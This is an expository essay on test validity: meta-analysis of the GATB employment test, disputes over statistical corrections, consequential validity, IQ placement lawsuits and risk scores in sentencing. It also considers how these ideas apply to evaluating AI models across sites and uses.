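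The analyst can now estimate how badly the test might do in a job that nobody has studied. In a normal distribution, 90% of values are above the point 1.28 standard deviations below the mean. This point is the 90% credibility value:

$$0.20 - 1.28 \times 0.07 = 0.11$$

If the new job belongs to the same population as the studied jobs, there is a 90% chance that its true correlation is above 0.11. A confidence interval for the average correlation doesn't give this probability, because it can become very narrow with enough studies even if the test works far better in some jobs than in others.

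A credibility value of 0.11 supports the claim that the test has some predictive value in nearly all such jobs, but not the stronger claim that it works equally well in all of them, which Schmidt and colleagues wanted to defend. With three refinements to the method, they raised the average share of variance due to statistical artefacts from 70% to 82% and cut the average standard deviation of the true correlations from 0.150 to 0.106. They attributed the remaining variance to six other sources of error that they could not correct for. In three sets of studies where a single research team had used the same tests and criteria in many organisations, artefacts accounted for all the variation on average. These results make the stronger claim plausible, though a standard deviation of 0.106 still leaves some variation unexplained. An employer deciding whether to skip a study usually needs to know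 only that the test has some predictive value.

Analysts then usually correct the average itself, for two reasons. One is that supervisors' ratings are unreliable. If two supervisors rate the same workers and their ratings correlate 0.60, some of the differences in ratings reflect the supervisor rather than the worker, and no test could predict that part. The correction is to divide the observed correlation by the square root of the reliability:

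$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\text{reliability}}}$$

The other reason is range restriction. An employer wants to know how well a test distinguishes between applicants, but most studies test employees, who may differ less from each other because the weakest applicants never got the job. A narrower range of scores lowers the correlation. If U is the standard deviation of applicants' scores divided by that of employees' scores, the corrected correlation is

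$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{Ur}{\sqrt{1+(U^2-1)r^2}}$$

Both corrections estimate correlations that nobody observed. The first estimates a correlation with ratings that no supervisor made, and the second estimates one for applicants whom, in most cases, no researcher tested. The corrections are reasonable, but their results depend on the reliability of the ratings and the range of applicants' scores, and researchers often have to guess both.

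### From 500 jobs to 12,000

The Employment Service's test was the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB). Its 12 tests cover skills from vocabulary and arithmetic to finger dexterity (Salgado and Moscoso, 2019, *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria*). Hunter combined the results into a cognitive, a perceptual and a psychomotor score. According to *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), the researchers who had studied the GATB since the 1940s originally meant to develop a separate set of tests for each job. They mostly tested current employees, and when they tested applicants, they did not show the employer the scores.

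Hunter pooled 515 of these studies for the Employment Service and sorted jobs into five families by complexity. The service developed a formula for predicting performance in each family and maintained that the five covered virtually all jobs, as *A concurrent validation study of the United States Employment Service's validity generalization* (1987) records. A job centre could therefore assign an unstudied job to a family and use that family's formula to decide which applicants to send to the employer.

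A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government, reviewed the programme in a 1989 report edited by John Hartigan and Alexandra Wigdor. One chapter, *GATB Validities*, compares Hunter's studies with 264 newer ones from the 1970s and 1980s. Each set covered about 38,500 workers.

| Score | Observed average, older studies | Observed average, newer studies | Hunter's corrected estimate, older studies | Committee's corrected estimate, newer studies |
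|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Perceptual | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Psychomotor | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

The observed averages fell for all three scores. (The committee gives the newer cognitive average as 0.21 in this comparison but 0.20 in the analysis that led to its corrected estimate.) Chance cannot explain the fall in the psychomotor average, because the standard error of the difference is only about 0.01 with this many studies.

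The committee could not find a cause for the decline. The criterion had not changed, since 83% of both the older and the newer studies used job performance, mostly supervisors' ratings, and the rest used success in training. A change in the mix of jobs did not explain the decline either, because it also appeared within job families. In the family of jobs that involve setting up machines and precision work, the cognitive correlation fell from 0.34 to 0.16. Range restriction was slightly less severe in the newer studies, which should have raised their correlations.

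Some people wanted to discount the newer studies because researchers had rushed them to collect data on minority workers, often combining employees from many companies. Companies might judge workers differently, which would make the combined ratings less reliable. The committee checked the raw data from 174 studies and found that calculating the correlation separately for each employer made almost no difference. The larger share of Black workers, for whom the correlations were lower, could explain only a little of the fall in correlations. The committee speculated that jobs had come to need less manual skill, but this would hardly explain the fall for the other scores, and military researchers had seen no similar decline for the armed forces' test.

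### What the corrections did

Most of the gap between Hunter's 0.47 and the committee's 0.22 comes from the corrections. Hunter assumed that job performance ratings had a reliability of 0.60, and correcting for that raises a correlation by 29%. The committee preferred 0.80, which raises it by 12%. Little data supported either figure, as only four GATB studies had compared the ratings of different supervisors.

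Hunter also assumed that the applicants for any job were as varied as the whole US workforce. The committee found this hard to believe, since highly educated people seldom apply for minimum-wage jobs and school leavers seldom apply to be managers. It had no data on actual applicants, so it didn't correct for range restriction, though it accepted that this probably had some effect. It estimated that Hunter's approach implied employees' scores varied 80% as much as applicants' scores. Correcting for that difference raises a modest correlation by another 25%.

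Hunter's two corrections together multiply a correlation by 1.61, which raises an observed 0.25 to about 0.40. The committee's single correction, applied to the same workers, tests and ratings, raises it to 0.28.

Hunter's published figure was even higher because he used a stronger correction than the committee's calculation suggests. According to Salgado and Moscoso, he estimated that employees' scores varied only 67% as much as applicants'. Correcting 0.25 for a reliability of 0.60 and then for that ratio gives about 0.45, the average Hunter reported for job performance. Studies of training success, for which he found 0.54, raised the overall figure to 0.47.

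Applying the committee's correction to the older data would have given a cognitive estimate of 0.28. Calculated this way, the corrections account for 0.19 of the 0.25 gap and the newer data for the other 0.06. Changing the data first gives the data a larger share, but the corrections still account for more than half.

The committee based its final estimates on all the scores across the five job families. It put the average correlation with supervisors' ratings at about 0.25 for the newer studies, 0.35 for the older ones and 0.30 overall, with about 90% of the studied jobs between 0.20 and 0.40. The 0.35 figure is puzzling, because a 12% increase would raise the older studies' average from 0.25 to only 0.28, and the chapter does not show the calculation.

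A correlation of 0.30 is useful to an employer who hires many people, but it is a weak basis for predicting how any one of them will perform. The committee wrote a sample score report to show employers this. In it, a majority-group applicant who scored higher than 84% of that group has a 60% chance of being a better-than-average worker, and one who scored higher than 16% has a 40% chance.

### Why the committee wanted more studies

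In *Central Recommendations*, the committee accepted validity generalization, the principle that results from some jobs can reasonably be expected to hold for similar jobs. It also agreed that the range of correlations in the 500 studied jobs would roughly hold for the kinds of job that the Employment Service usually filled. But it knew too little about how those 500 jobs compared with the other 11,500 to extend this conclusion to the whole economy. Employers had chosen to take part in the studies, so the jobs were not a random sample. A credibility value describes the population that the studied jobs came from, and no amount of data on those jobs can show that a different job belongs to that population.

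Changes over time posed a similar problem. The older studies could show how much the correlation varied between jobs, but not that it would fall over the following decade. Because it had fallen and nobody knew why, the committee asked for continuing studies of different jobs and of the same jobs at different times.

The committee also worried that job seekers would have a strong reason to prepare for the test once it decided who got an interview. People who took it in the original studies had little reason to, because employers never saw the scores. The GATB was easy to coach people for because it was a speeded test, with more questions than anyone could hope to finish. A coach could teach people to fill in all the remaining blanks in the last minute. If each question had four options, 20 blind guesses would add five correct answers on average without any increase in ability. The committee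 warned that unless the Employment Service changed the speeded format, the test "will not retain its validity when given a gatekeeping function" that people knew about.

The test also had too few versions to keep its questions secret, whereas the Defense Department developed three new versions of its own test every four years. The committee therefore recommended that, before any expansion, the test have new versions, better security and less dependence on speed. The low-stakes studies Hunter pooled could not have revealed this weakness, however many there were, because none gave people the same incentive to exploit it.

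A correlation with job performance also does not show that using the test improves hiring. The committee found too few controlled studies of the referral system to say whether it had produced the expected gains. In Kane's terms, the pooled studies supported the inference from test scores to job performance but gave little evidence for the decision to refer people by score.

### The dispute over range restriction

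Hunter's estimate remained influential long after the committee's report. In 1998, he and Schmidt published a summary of research on hiring methods that gave cognitive tests a validity coefficient of 0.51. The figure came from the older GATB studies of medium-complexity jobs, where the observed average was 0.28. Correcting for unreliable ratings raised it to 0.36, and correcting for range restriction raised it to 0.51.

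Sackett and colleagues (2022) accept the first of these corrections but reject the second. They distinguish predictive studies, which usually test applicants and follow up those who are hired, from concurrent studies, which test people already in the job. If an employer hires the half of applicants who score highest on the test, the standard deviation of scores among those hired is 60% of that among all applicants. But if the employer hires the top 30% on an interview that correlates 0.50 with the test, the figure is about 90%.

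About 80% of the studies in a typical meta-analysis are concurrent, but usually only predictive studies contain the applicant data needed to measure range restriction. Analysts had taken a large correction from the predictive studies and applied it to every study. One European meta-analysis had measured or inferred range restriction in 20 of its 120 studies. The corrections for range restriction and unreliable ratings together raised its average from 0.29 to 0.62, even though 78% of the studies were concurrent.

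The GATB was an especially clear case because employers had not used its scores in hiring. For Hunter's ratio of 67% to be right, they would have had to be extremely selective and use another method that correlated about 0.90 with the GATB. In the newer GATB studies, the ratio was 94%. Sackett and colleagues combined both sets of GATB studies with two European meta-analyses, left out the correction for range restriction, and arrived at an estimate of 0.31.

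*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports a still lower figure, from a meta-analysis by Griebe and colleagues of 113 studies from this century. The observed average was 0.16, or 0.23 after both corrections. Griebe and colleagues suggest that manufacturing jobs, which dominated the older data, have become less common, and that teamwork now counts for more in how employers judge performance. If so, the older studies may have been right about the jobs they covered, but those jobs differ from the ones in the newer studies.

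Critics objected mainly to leaving out the correction for range restriction. Oh, Le and Roth argued that restriction can be substantial in concurrent studies too. Sackett and colleagues agreed that this can happen if the original hiring method correlates above 0.70 with the test and the employer takes 10% of applicants or fewer, but thought it implausible that the average study met those conditions. Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, replied that a lack of data about restriction does not show that there was none. They also cited earlier meta-analyses in which predictive and concurrent studies produced similar correlations, which would be surprising if restriction were much greater in one kind of study. They would estimate the variation among applicants from national norms, adjusted downwards because applicants for one job vary less than applicants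 in general.

Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, argues that people sort themselves into jobs by ability even when no employer tests them. Employers ask for qualifications and hold interviews, both of which partly reflect cognitive ability. He also objects that the 0.51 figure was for jobs of medium complexity and the 0.31 figure was for jobs of all kinds, so they do not measure the same thing.

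Kulikowski's first argument gives good reason to think an uncorrected estimate is somewhat too low, but it does not justify a correction as large as Hunter's. Salgado and Moscoso cite a 2014 analysis of GATB data by Berry and colleagues, which put the ratio at 88% on average. With that ratio, the 0.36 for jobs of medium complexity rises to about 0.40. In the other direction, Schmidt and colleagues applied a newer formula for indirect restriction to Hunter's results in 2008 and obtained 0.62. Researchers can therefore turn the same observed 0.28 into 0.36, 0.40, 0.51 or 0.62, depending on what they assume about applicants.

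An employer deciding whether to rely on these results should consider how much they vary between settings as well as their average. In the revised estimates, structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same planned questions, have the highest average correlation with job performance, at 0.42. But the standard deviation is 0.19, so the correlation would be below 0.18 in one setting in ten. Questionnaires about past experience, scored by how well each answer has predicted performance, have a lower average of 0.38, but their correlation would be below 0.26 in one setting in ten. Sackett and colleagues suggest that a cautious employer might prefer the questionnaire.

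They also say that a local study still has value when a meta-analysis exists, and point to Bayesian methods for combining the two. Suppose an employer starts from the newer GATB results, with an average correlation of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.07, and finds a correlation of only 0.05 among its own workers. If it tested 75 people, the local result gets a weight of about 28%, and the combined estimate is 0.16. If it tested 500, the weight is about 73% and the estimate falls to 0.09. Schmidt and Hunter were right that a small local study should not outweigh hundreds of others, but a local study can outweigh them if it is large enough.

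### Borrowing a single study

US regulators had set stricter conditions for borrowing evidence. Four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978, and these required evidence of validity when a hiring method put a racial, ethnic or sex group at a substantial disadvantage. An employer could use a criterion-related study from another employer or a test publisher if it met three conditions:

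- The study clearly showed that the test was valid.
- Workers in the two jobs performed substantially the same major work behaviours, and analyses of both jobs demonstrated this.
- The study examined fairness for each race, sex and ethnic group that made up a significant part of the borrower's labour market. If it did not, and the borrower could not feasibly investigate fairness itself, the borrower could use the study for the time being.

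Even then, the employer could not rely on the study if other differences between the two settings were likely to affect validity significantly.

Hunter's job families probably would not have met the second condition, because he grouped jobs by complexity, and two jobs in the same family might have hardly any tasks in common. Supporters of validity generalization could reply that similar tasks matter little if a cognitive test predicts performance in nearly every job. The GATB data only partly support this reply, since the correlations were positive on average in every family but varied between families.

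The committee's findings on race show why the third condition mattered. *Differential Validity and Differential Prediction*, another chapter of its report, covers 72 studies with at least 50 Black and 50 nonminority employees each. The test's average correlation with performance was 0.12 for Black employees and 0.19 for nonminority employees, and in a quarter of the studies it was 0.03 or less for Black employees. An employer with mostly Black applicants who relied on the overall average would have overestimated how well the test predicted their performance. Small samples explain some of the low results, but not the difference between the averages.

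The committee also found that some employers thought the government's approval of the GATB protected them from legal challenge, and asked the Employment Service to correct them.

### Does AI evaluation have what the method needs?

Repeating Hunter's GATB analysis for AI would require studies that compare models' test scores with their performance in real work. A benchmark score alone is like one worker's GATB result, and even thousands of them would not show whether high scorers do the job better.

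Each study would also need many models. NIST's analysis of benchmark accuracy included 22. With that many models and a true correlation of 0.50, the standard error would be 0.16, so a study could easily find a correlation anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. Range restriction would also be a problem. Benchmark scores may predict performance well across all models but less well among the best few, whose scores are close together, and a buyer usually chooses from those.

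More often, a buyer has already chosen a model and wants to know how it will do at a new site. The same approach can help here, with sensitivity (the share of urgent messages the model catches) in place of the correlation. Suppose 20 clinics test one model on their own patients' messages. Its average sensitivity is 0.85, and after the analyst removes sampling error, the standard deviation between clinics is 0.08. The 90% credibility value is 0.85 − 1.28 × 0.08, or about 0.75. If another clinic resembles these 20, there is a 90% chance the model will catch at least three-quarters of its urgent messages. For some decisions, that might be enough to begin with a small local check instead of a full study.

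To pool their results, the clinics would have to run the model in the same configuration. Starace found that changing the scaffold can change a model's score a lot, so an average across different scaffolds might describe none of them. The clinics would also need to agree on what counts as urgent. The GATB researchers had a standard rating form for supervisors, whereas AI evaluators often define success in their own way.

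The studied sites must also resemble the new one in the ways that affect the model's performance. The models that Basu and colleagues tested did far worse on real messages than on scripted ones. If all 20 clinics had used similar scripts, their results might have agreed closely, giving a high credibility value. That value would have been badly misleading for real patients, because the variation between the clinics' results would not have included the difference between scripted and real messages.

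The GATB researchers had decades to accumulate studies of one test. Developers often replace a language model within months, so by the time 20 clinics have tested a model, the next clinic may be buying its successor. Results from the old model are then evidence about the new one only if the two make similar mistakes, and someone has to check whether they do.

An organisation that runs the same model at many sites, for the same decision and with the same measure of success, could probably meet these conditions. A hospital group with 20 message lines could perhaps predict fairly well how the model would do on a twenty-first. But the group could not use those results to predict how well the model would choose which discharged patients its nurses should phone.

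## Do the effects of a new use count against validity?

Suppose the hospital goes ahead and lets the urgency model choose which patients its nurses phone, and after six months it finds that patients who write little English hardly ever get a call. This effect is clearly bad, but psychologists have disagreed since the 1970s about whether such an effect also counts as evidence against validity. The view that it can count is known as consequential validity.

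### Messick's condition

People usually credit Messick with the idea that a test's effects bear on its validity, but he rejected "consequential validity" as a separate type of validity and counted a bad effect against validity only when it came from one of two faults in the test. In construct underrepresentation, the test leaves out part of what it is supposed to measure. In construct-irrelevant variance, the scores also reflect something else. If the test describes people correctly and harm follows anyway, he called the harm a problem of social policy.

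One of his examples is a test of subject knowledge that is needlessly hard to read, so poor readers score lower than other pupils who know just as much. Suppose 30% of pupils still learning English fail a science test, compared with 10% of other pupils. The school then reads the questions aloud to similar pupils, and the failure rates are 12% for those learning English and 10% for the others. Reading accounts for 18 of the 20 percentage points between the groups, and that part of the gap counts against the test as a measure of science. The remaining two points may reflect a difference in what the pupils know, perhaps because some of those learning English missed lessons, and the remedy for that is better teaching.

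The same reading demands may be harmless in another use. Messick notes that reading skill is relevant if the only aim is to predict a criterion that itself requires reading. A college could therefore keep the difficult wording to predict who will cope with a course taught from long textbooks. So an effect that counts against validity in one use of a score may not count against it in another.

Besides the absence of these two faults, Messick wanted evidence, before anyone acts on scores, that the scores are relevant to the purpose and that the benefits of using them justify the costs. He suggested comparing the proposed use with alternatives, such as training workers instead of selecting them. If the nurses' calls neither harmed nor helped anyone, the hospital would fail the requirement to show benefits.

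Messick's work supports both sides of the later dispute. In *Test Validity and the Ethics of Assessment* (1979), he treated the adequacy of a test as a scientific question and the appropriateness of its use as an ethical one. By the 1990s he had placed both under validity.

### The right concern under the wrong name?

In 1997 James Popham, an educational measurement specialist, called consequential validity the right concern but the wrong concept. He agreed that people who make and use tests should study the tests' effects, but objected to calling this validity. William Mehrens made a similar point that year with a medical comparison. If a man has a high reading on a PSA test, a blood test used to look for prostate cancer, and surgery leaves him worse off, that doesn't make the reading a less accurate sign of cancer.

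In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek quotes this comparison and proposes separating the question of what scores mean from the question of whether people should use them for a particular purpose. He reserves the word "validity" for the first and calls the second "justification".

A high school might require pupils to pass a biology exam to get a diploma. If experts find that the exam matches the syllabus, this supports treating its scores as a measure of biology knowledge, but does not show that a diploma should depend on them. If the requirement persuades more pupils to stay in school, that benefit does not show that the exam measures biology knowledge. Strong evidence about what the scores mean cannot make up for weak evidence about whether to require the exam, or the reverse. Cizek wants a separate justification for each use, with evidence about its effects,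 costs, alternatives and fairness. He would borrow the methods of programme evaluation, the field that studies whether social and educational programmes work.

Cizek allows that effects can occasionally reveal what a score means. In an experiment described by the psychologist Robert Guion, men and women packed golf balls from an assembly line placed very close to them. The men had longer arms on average and were too cramped to work fast. Their higher failure rate showed that the scores partly reflected arm length. Messick would also count this effect, as construct-irrelevant variance, so he and Cizek agree about which effects bear on the meaning of a score.

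Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, defends a broader view. She argues that proposing a use means claiming it will achieve something, so anyone who calls a test valid for that use has to check the claim and look for likely side effects. She excludes some considerations, such as the price of the test. In her view, an IQ test may be valid enough for research on how alcohol in pregnancy affects children's thinking but not for placing children in special education.

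Shepard replies to Cizek that even the evidence about what scores mean depends on how they are used. A researcher who checks whether an exam matches the curriculum has to know which curriculum. The exam should match the new standards if the state uses it to track progress towards them, but the old standards if the state uses it to award diplomas to pupils who were taught under those. This is true, but it does not refute Cizek's distinction, because once researchers know which curriculum applies, they can check the match without knowing what happens to pupils who fail.

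Shepard's argument about language is harder to answer. She thinks that narrowing the definition of "valid" now would mislead everyone who learned the broader one. Measurement specialists taught judges, officials and parents to rely on the word, and most of these people take it to mean that a test is adequate for its purpose. In 1971 the US Supreme Court ruled against an employer whose tests had screened out Black workers, because the company had no evidence that the tests related to the jobs. The court required a test to "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract".

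Cizek also says that nobody has produced the single overall judgment of meaning and use that Messick called for. Shepard answers that whole programmes of research have done so, citing, among other examples, the National Research Council's study of the GATB. But the Council's committee accepted the scores as predictors for similar jobs while leaving open whether using them had improved hiring. A single verdict would have hidden this difference, so the example supports Cizek's view at least as much as Shepard's.

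Kane keeps both questions under validity but treats them as separate steps in an argument, which gives Cizek most of the separation he wants. In a passage that Cizek quotes, Kane grants that the profession could evaluate uses under a heading other than validity, but warns that it would then have to rewrite much of its advice to test developers and users. Cizek replies that the profession should rewrite that advice.

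### IQ tests and special classes in California

In *Larry P. v. Riles* (1979), Judge Robert Peckham of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on a claim that IQ tests led schools to wrongly place Black children in classes for the "educable mentally retarded", the official term at the time. The case depended on whether schools had validated the tests for this use. State law required an IQ test before a child was placed in one of these classes, which taught social and job skills, with academic work a minor part. The classes did not prepare children to return to ordinary lessons, and a study in Riverside found that fewer than 20% ever did.

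In 1976–77, Black children made up 10% of California's pupils and 25% of the children in these classes, so they were about three times as likely as other children to be in one. In the 20 districts where most of the state's Black pupils lived, the figures were 27.5% and 62%. Total enrolment in the classes had fallen from 57,148 to 19,289 in eight years, partly because a 1970 law lowered the highest qualifying score to about 70. By the state's count, the share of Black children in them had hardly changed.

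Federal regulations required that schools use tests "validated for the specific purpose for which they are used". The state defended the tests as predictors of school performance, as an employer might defend a hiring test as a predictor of job performance. Peckham rejected the comparison because an employer may turn away people who will probably do badly, but a school may not deny children the chance to learn for that reason. The prediction was also of little use, since these children were already doing badly at school, and past schoolwork predicted future schoolwork better than the tests did. The placement would also make the prediction come true, because children in a class that neglects academic skills will fall behind in them.

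The state therefore had to show that the tests could identify children who lacked the mental ability to benefit from ordinary classes, even with extra help, and that they could do so for Black children specifically. It had no such evidence. The publishers had developed the tests on white, mostly middle-class children, and David Wechsler, who devised one of the main tests, had said in 1944 that they were not valid for Black Americans. A state official with no expertise in testing had drawn up the approved list in the summer of 1969, mainly by counting which tests schools already used.

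Peckham added that the tests would have failed even as predictors, because they predicted grades less well for Black children. The evidence for this was weaker than for his main finding. In a study of 201 Black and 430 white children, test scores correlated with grades at 0.14 for Black children and 0.25 for white children, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five. A second study found a wider gap, 0.20 against 0.46. One of the state's own experts accepted that there was some difference but attributed part of it to the narrower spread of Black children's scores, the same range restriction that complicated the GATB results.

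It is also hard to tell how much the tests contributed to the imbalance. California stopped using them for these placements in early 1975. Over the next two school years, the Black share of enrolment rose from 23% to 25% in the state's figures but fell from 27% to 17% in federal figures. Neither series isolates the effect of removing the tests, because the average child had been in the classes for more than four years, so many of the children counted in 1976–77 had entered before the change.

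In the ruling, the harm done by the classes helped determine what the tests had to be valid for, a point often missing from the debate between Cizek and Shepard. If the classes had been short remedial courses, evidence that low scorers would struggle at school might have been enough. Because a placement could end a child's academic education, Peckham required evidence that the child could not learn in an ordinary class.

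The state superintendent appealed. In *Larry P. By Lucille P. v. Riles* (1986), first announced in early 1984, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the part of the ruling based on federal statutes but reversed the part based on the Constitution. Peckham had also found that officials intended to segregate Black children, but the duty to validate the tests did not depend on that finding. Donald Bersoff, counsel for the American Psychological Association, told Education Week (1984) that the case was a warning to people who use the tests in schools.

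In 1986, Peckham extended the ban beyond the use he had examined. Black parents who wanted their children tested challenged the extension. In 1992 he withdrew it and planned hearings on whether a ban was still needed to keep Black children out of "dead-end" classes, the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported.

### The opposite ruling in Chicago

Nine months after Peckham's decision, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois reached the opposite conclusion about the same kinds of test in *Parents in Action on Special Ed. (PASE) v. Hannon* (1980). The figures were similar to California's. Black children made up 62% of Chicago's pupils and 82% of those in the equivalent classes, and were nearly three times as likely as white children to be in one. Several experts testified in both cases.

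Judge Grady found the experts on both sides unconvincing, so he went through three IQ tests question by question. He found nine questions that were biased or suspect. One was "What does a stomach do?" A witness said that many Black children answer that it growls, because their families do not have enough to eat. Grady decided that nine questions among hundreds could hardly ever change a placement, especially since the IQ test was only one step. A teacher first had to report a problem, and a meeting of specialists and parents later considered the whole case. In a sample of children the city's psychologists had examined, only 54% of those with IQs from 55 to 59 ended up in the special classes.

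The schools had wrongly placed the two girls who brought the case, but Grady attributed this to learning disabilities that a psychologist should have spotted in the pattern of their scores. He criticised Peckham for discussing specific questions on only one page of a long opinion.

But reading the questions is a weak way to look for bias. A question that looks harmless may be harder for one group than for equally able children in another, and only data on their answers can reveal this. Grady's argument about the other steps is better, because the harm a flawed score does depends on what else people consider before they act on it.

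The judges also put the burden of proof on different sides. Peckham required the state to show that it had validated the tests for these placements, while Grady required the parents to show that the tests were biased. There was little good evidence on either point, and the side with the burden lost in both courts.

### Does the placement help?

Neither ruling depended on whether children did better in the special classes than similar children did elsewhere. A National Research Council panel, which Messick helped to lead, made this the central question in 1982. The panel's task was to explain why minority children and boys were overrepresented in the classes. As Shepard recounts, it began by asking why that was a problem. If the classes had taught children better than ordinary lessons would, being placed in one would have been an advantage. But the research the panel reviewed described harmful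 labels and poor teaching.

The panel concluded that an assessment used for placement should identify needs that schools can meet with effective teaching. It thought measures of reading comprehension or everyday behaviour might be more useful than IQ. But those measures would not be valid for placement either if the placement did not work.

Accurate prediction is not enough. Suppose an IQ test predicts progress in ordinary classes perfectly: children who score below 70 make half a year's progress in a year, and everyone else makes a full year's. In a special class, the low scorers might make 0.7 of a year's progress or only 0.3. The test is equally accurate in both cases, but the placement helps the children in the first and harms them in the second. Only a comparison of similar children in the two kinds of class could show whether the placement helps or harms.

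The panel's report also gives an example of a test that leaves out part of the construct. The National Academies' *Placement in Special Education*, a chapter of the report, explains that the standard definition of retardation required both low intellectual functioning and difficulty coping with everyday life. An IQ cut-off of 70 alone would include about 2.3% of children. Studies that added a measure of everyday behaviour, or relied on school staff to nominate children first, found between 1.0% and 1.3%. A school that used IQ alone might therefore label about twice as many children as one that used further criteria.

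A child whom the school mislabels in this way has a complaint about the test, even under Messick's narrow condition, while one who meets the full definition but learns nothing in the special class has a complaint about the class. Shepard would call the test invalid for placing the second child, and Cizek would call its use unjustified. Messick would say that the score's meaning may be sound but that the evidence of benefit is missing.

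### When new stakes change the scores

If a state has long tested pupils to follow their progress and begins to rate teachers by the results, teachers gain a reason to drill pupils on the test, as with the bonuses based on algebra scores. Shepard cites a large body of research on high-stakes tests in general, which found that schools moved teaching time to the tested subjects and had pupils practise the test format, inflating the scores.

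If average scores rose by 8 points on the state's mathematics test after the ratings began, but by only 2 points on another test of the same material, scored on the same scale, most of the gain would probably reflect familiarity with the state's test. Messick calls this construct-irrelevant easiness, and Cizek would presumably treat it like the golf-ball experiment, as evidence about what the scores mean. So both would count it against validity. As with coaching for the GATB, the original low-stakes data could not have revealed it.

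### Who gathers the evidence for a repurposed model?

Shepard and Cizek would both want evidence about effects before the hospital relied on the urgency model to choose which patients its nurses phone. Both would ask the hospital to compare patients who get calls with similar patients who do not, and to look for groups the model overlooks. They would disagree about how to describe a bad result, and therefore about whether to blame the original evaluation.

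| What the hospital finds | Messick | Cizek | Shepard | Was the clinic's evaluation at fault? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model misses urgent replies from patients who write little English | Counts against validity | Counts against validity | Counts against validity | Only if it claimed to cover such patients |
| The flags are right, but the calls do not help | The meaning stands, but evidence of benefit is missing | The flags are valid, but their use is not justified | The flags are not valid for choosing calls | No, since it concerned which messages to open first |
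| Patients learn which words bring a call | Counts against validity | Counts against validity | Counts against validity | No, since patients had no such reason before |

Cizek and Shepard might also differ over who should gather the evidence. Under Cizek's division, the model's developer would naturally show that a flag means urgency, and the hospital, which proposed the calls, would show that they help. Shepard would expect more of a developer who advertised the model for choosing follow-up calls, because that developer would be promising a benefit and could not call the model valid for that purpose without evidence of it. If the developer had never suggested such a use, both views would leave the work to the hospital.

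Both the narrow and broad senses of "validity" can mislead a hospital manager. Under a narrow definition like Borsboom's, the manager may hear that the model is a valid measure of urgency and assume that its use for choosing calls has been approved. If validity also covers effects, the manager may hear that the model is "not valid" for choosing calls and switch it off on the clinic's message line too, where it still helps staff open urgent messages first.

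## What happened when prison risk scores were used in sentencing?

American prison and probation services use risk scores to decide how closely to supervise offenders and what treatment to give them. Around 2000, a few states began giving these scores to judges before sentencing. The questionnaires and predictions stayed the same, but the scores could now affect how long a sentence was as well as how it was served.

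### What corrections staff used the scores for

The Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R), which dates from 1995, is a survey that a probation officer or prison worker completes about an offender. It covers ten areas, including criminal history, work, family, friends, drug use and attitudes. Some answers come from records, while others are the officer's opinion of how much the offender needs to improve. In *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010), the Indiana Supreme Court quotes the publisher's claim that the LSI-R helps predict parole outcomes, success in halfway houses, misconduct in prison and reoffending. Staff could use it to allocate resources, set security levels and check whether treatment was working.

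COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) followed in 1998. The company Northpointe designed it to help corrections departments place and manage offenders and plan their treatment. A COMPAS report gives risk scores from 1 to 10 for misconduct before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. A separate part assesses needs such as housing, employment and help with drug use.

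COMPAS risk scores are ranks, not probabilities. Lightbourne (2017), in *Damned Lies & Criminal Sentencing Using Evidence-Based Tools*, explains that Northpointe compares each person with a group drawn from more than 30,000 assessments that prisons, jails, and parole and probation offices made in 2004 and 2005. Someone whose raw score is higher than 75% of the comparison group gets an 8. The same raw score would get a 4 if it were higher than only 35% of a different group. In Lightbourne's extreme example, the comparison group is murderers with a history of violence, and a low rank might not mean a low risk of violence.

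*The Use of Risk Assessment at Sentencing* (Hyatt and Chanenson, 2016) reports that researchers developed and tested most tools of this kind on people already serving sentences. Studies of COMPAS had mixed results, according to the Wisconsin Supreme Court in *State v. Loomis* (2016). New York's criminal justice agency found its predictions satisfactory. A 2007 study for California's prison department found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's own offenders, but the department's final report in 2010 was more favourable. On the usual measure of accuracy, the general scale reached 0.70, the conventional standard, but the violence scale did not. A value of 0.70 means that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender 70% of the time, and 0.50 is no better than chance. Wisconsin adopted COMPAS for its corrections officers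 in 2012 but had not completed a study of its own population by 2016.

All these studies compare scores with what people later did. They can support a claim about who is more likely to reoffend, but a judge cannot use them to determine whether a particular defendant would be less likely to reoffend after two years in prison than after two years on probation.

### Indiana's missing full stop

Anthony Malenchik, who was about 20, pleaded guilty in Indiana to receiving stolen property and admitted being a habitual offender. The probation department told the judge that he scored 41 on the LSI-R, which put him in the "High Risk/Needs" category, and that a second questionnaire suggested he was dependent on drugs or alcohol. The judge mentioned both results while criticising Malenchik's criminal record, and sentenced him to six years, two of them suspended.

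The judge called the risk of recidivism "quite high" and referred to the two tests, but the court reporter left out the punctuation, so the Indiana Supreme Court could not tell what the judge meant. The judge may have said that the risk was quite high according to the tests, which would make the scores evidence that Malenchik was dangerous. Or the judge may have said that, according to the tests, "we've got a number of things that we need to do", which would make the scores a guide to Malenchik's treatment.

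The court upheld Malenchik's sentence anyway, because his record and his behaviour on probation supported it without the scores. It quoted the LSI-R manual's statement that the tool "was never designed to assist in establishing the just penalty". It therefore ruled that a score is not a reason for a harsher or milder sentence and should not determine the total length. In a companion case, a defendant wanted a score to count in mitigation, and the court cited the same disclaimer (Indiana Courts, 2010).

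But the court also encouraged judges to use the scores when deciding how a defendant serves a sentence, including whether to suspend part of it. The scores can therefore still affect how long a defendant spends in custody. If a judge suspends two years of a six-year sentence, the total is still six years, but the defendant can expect to spend two fewer years in custody.

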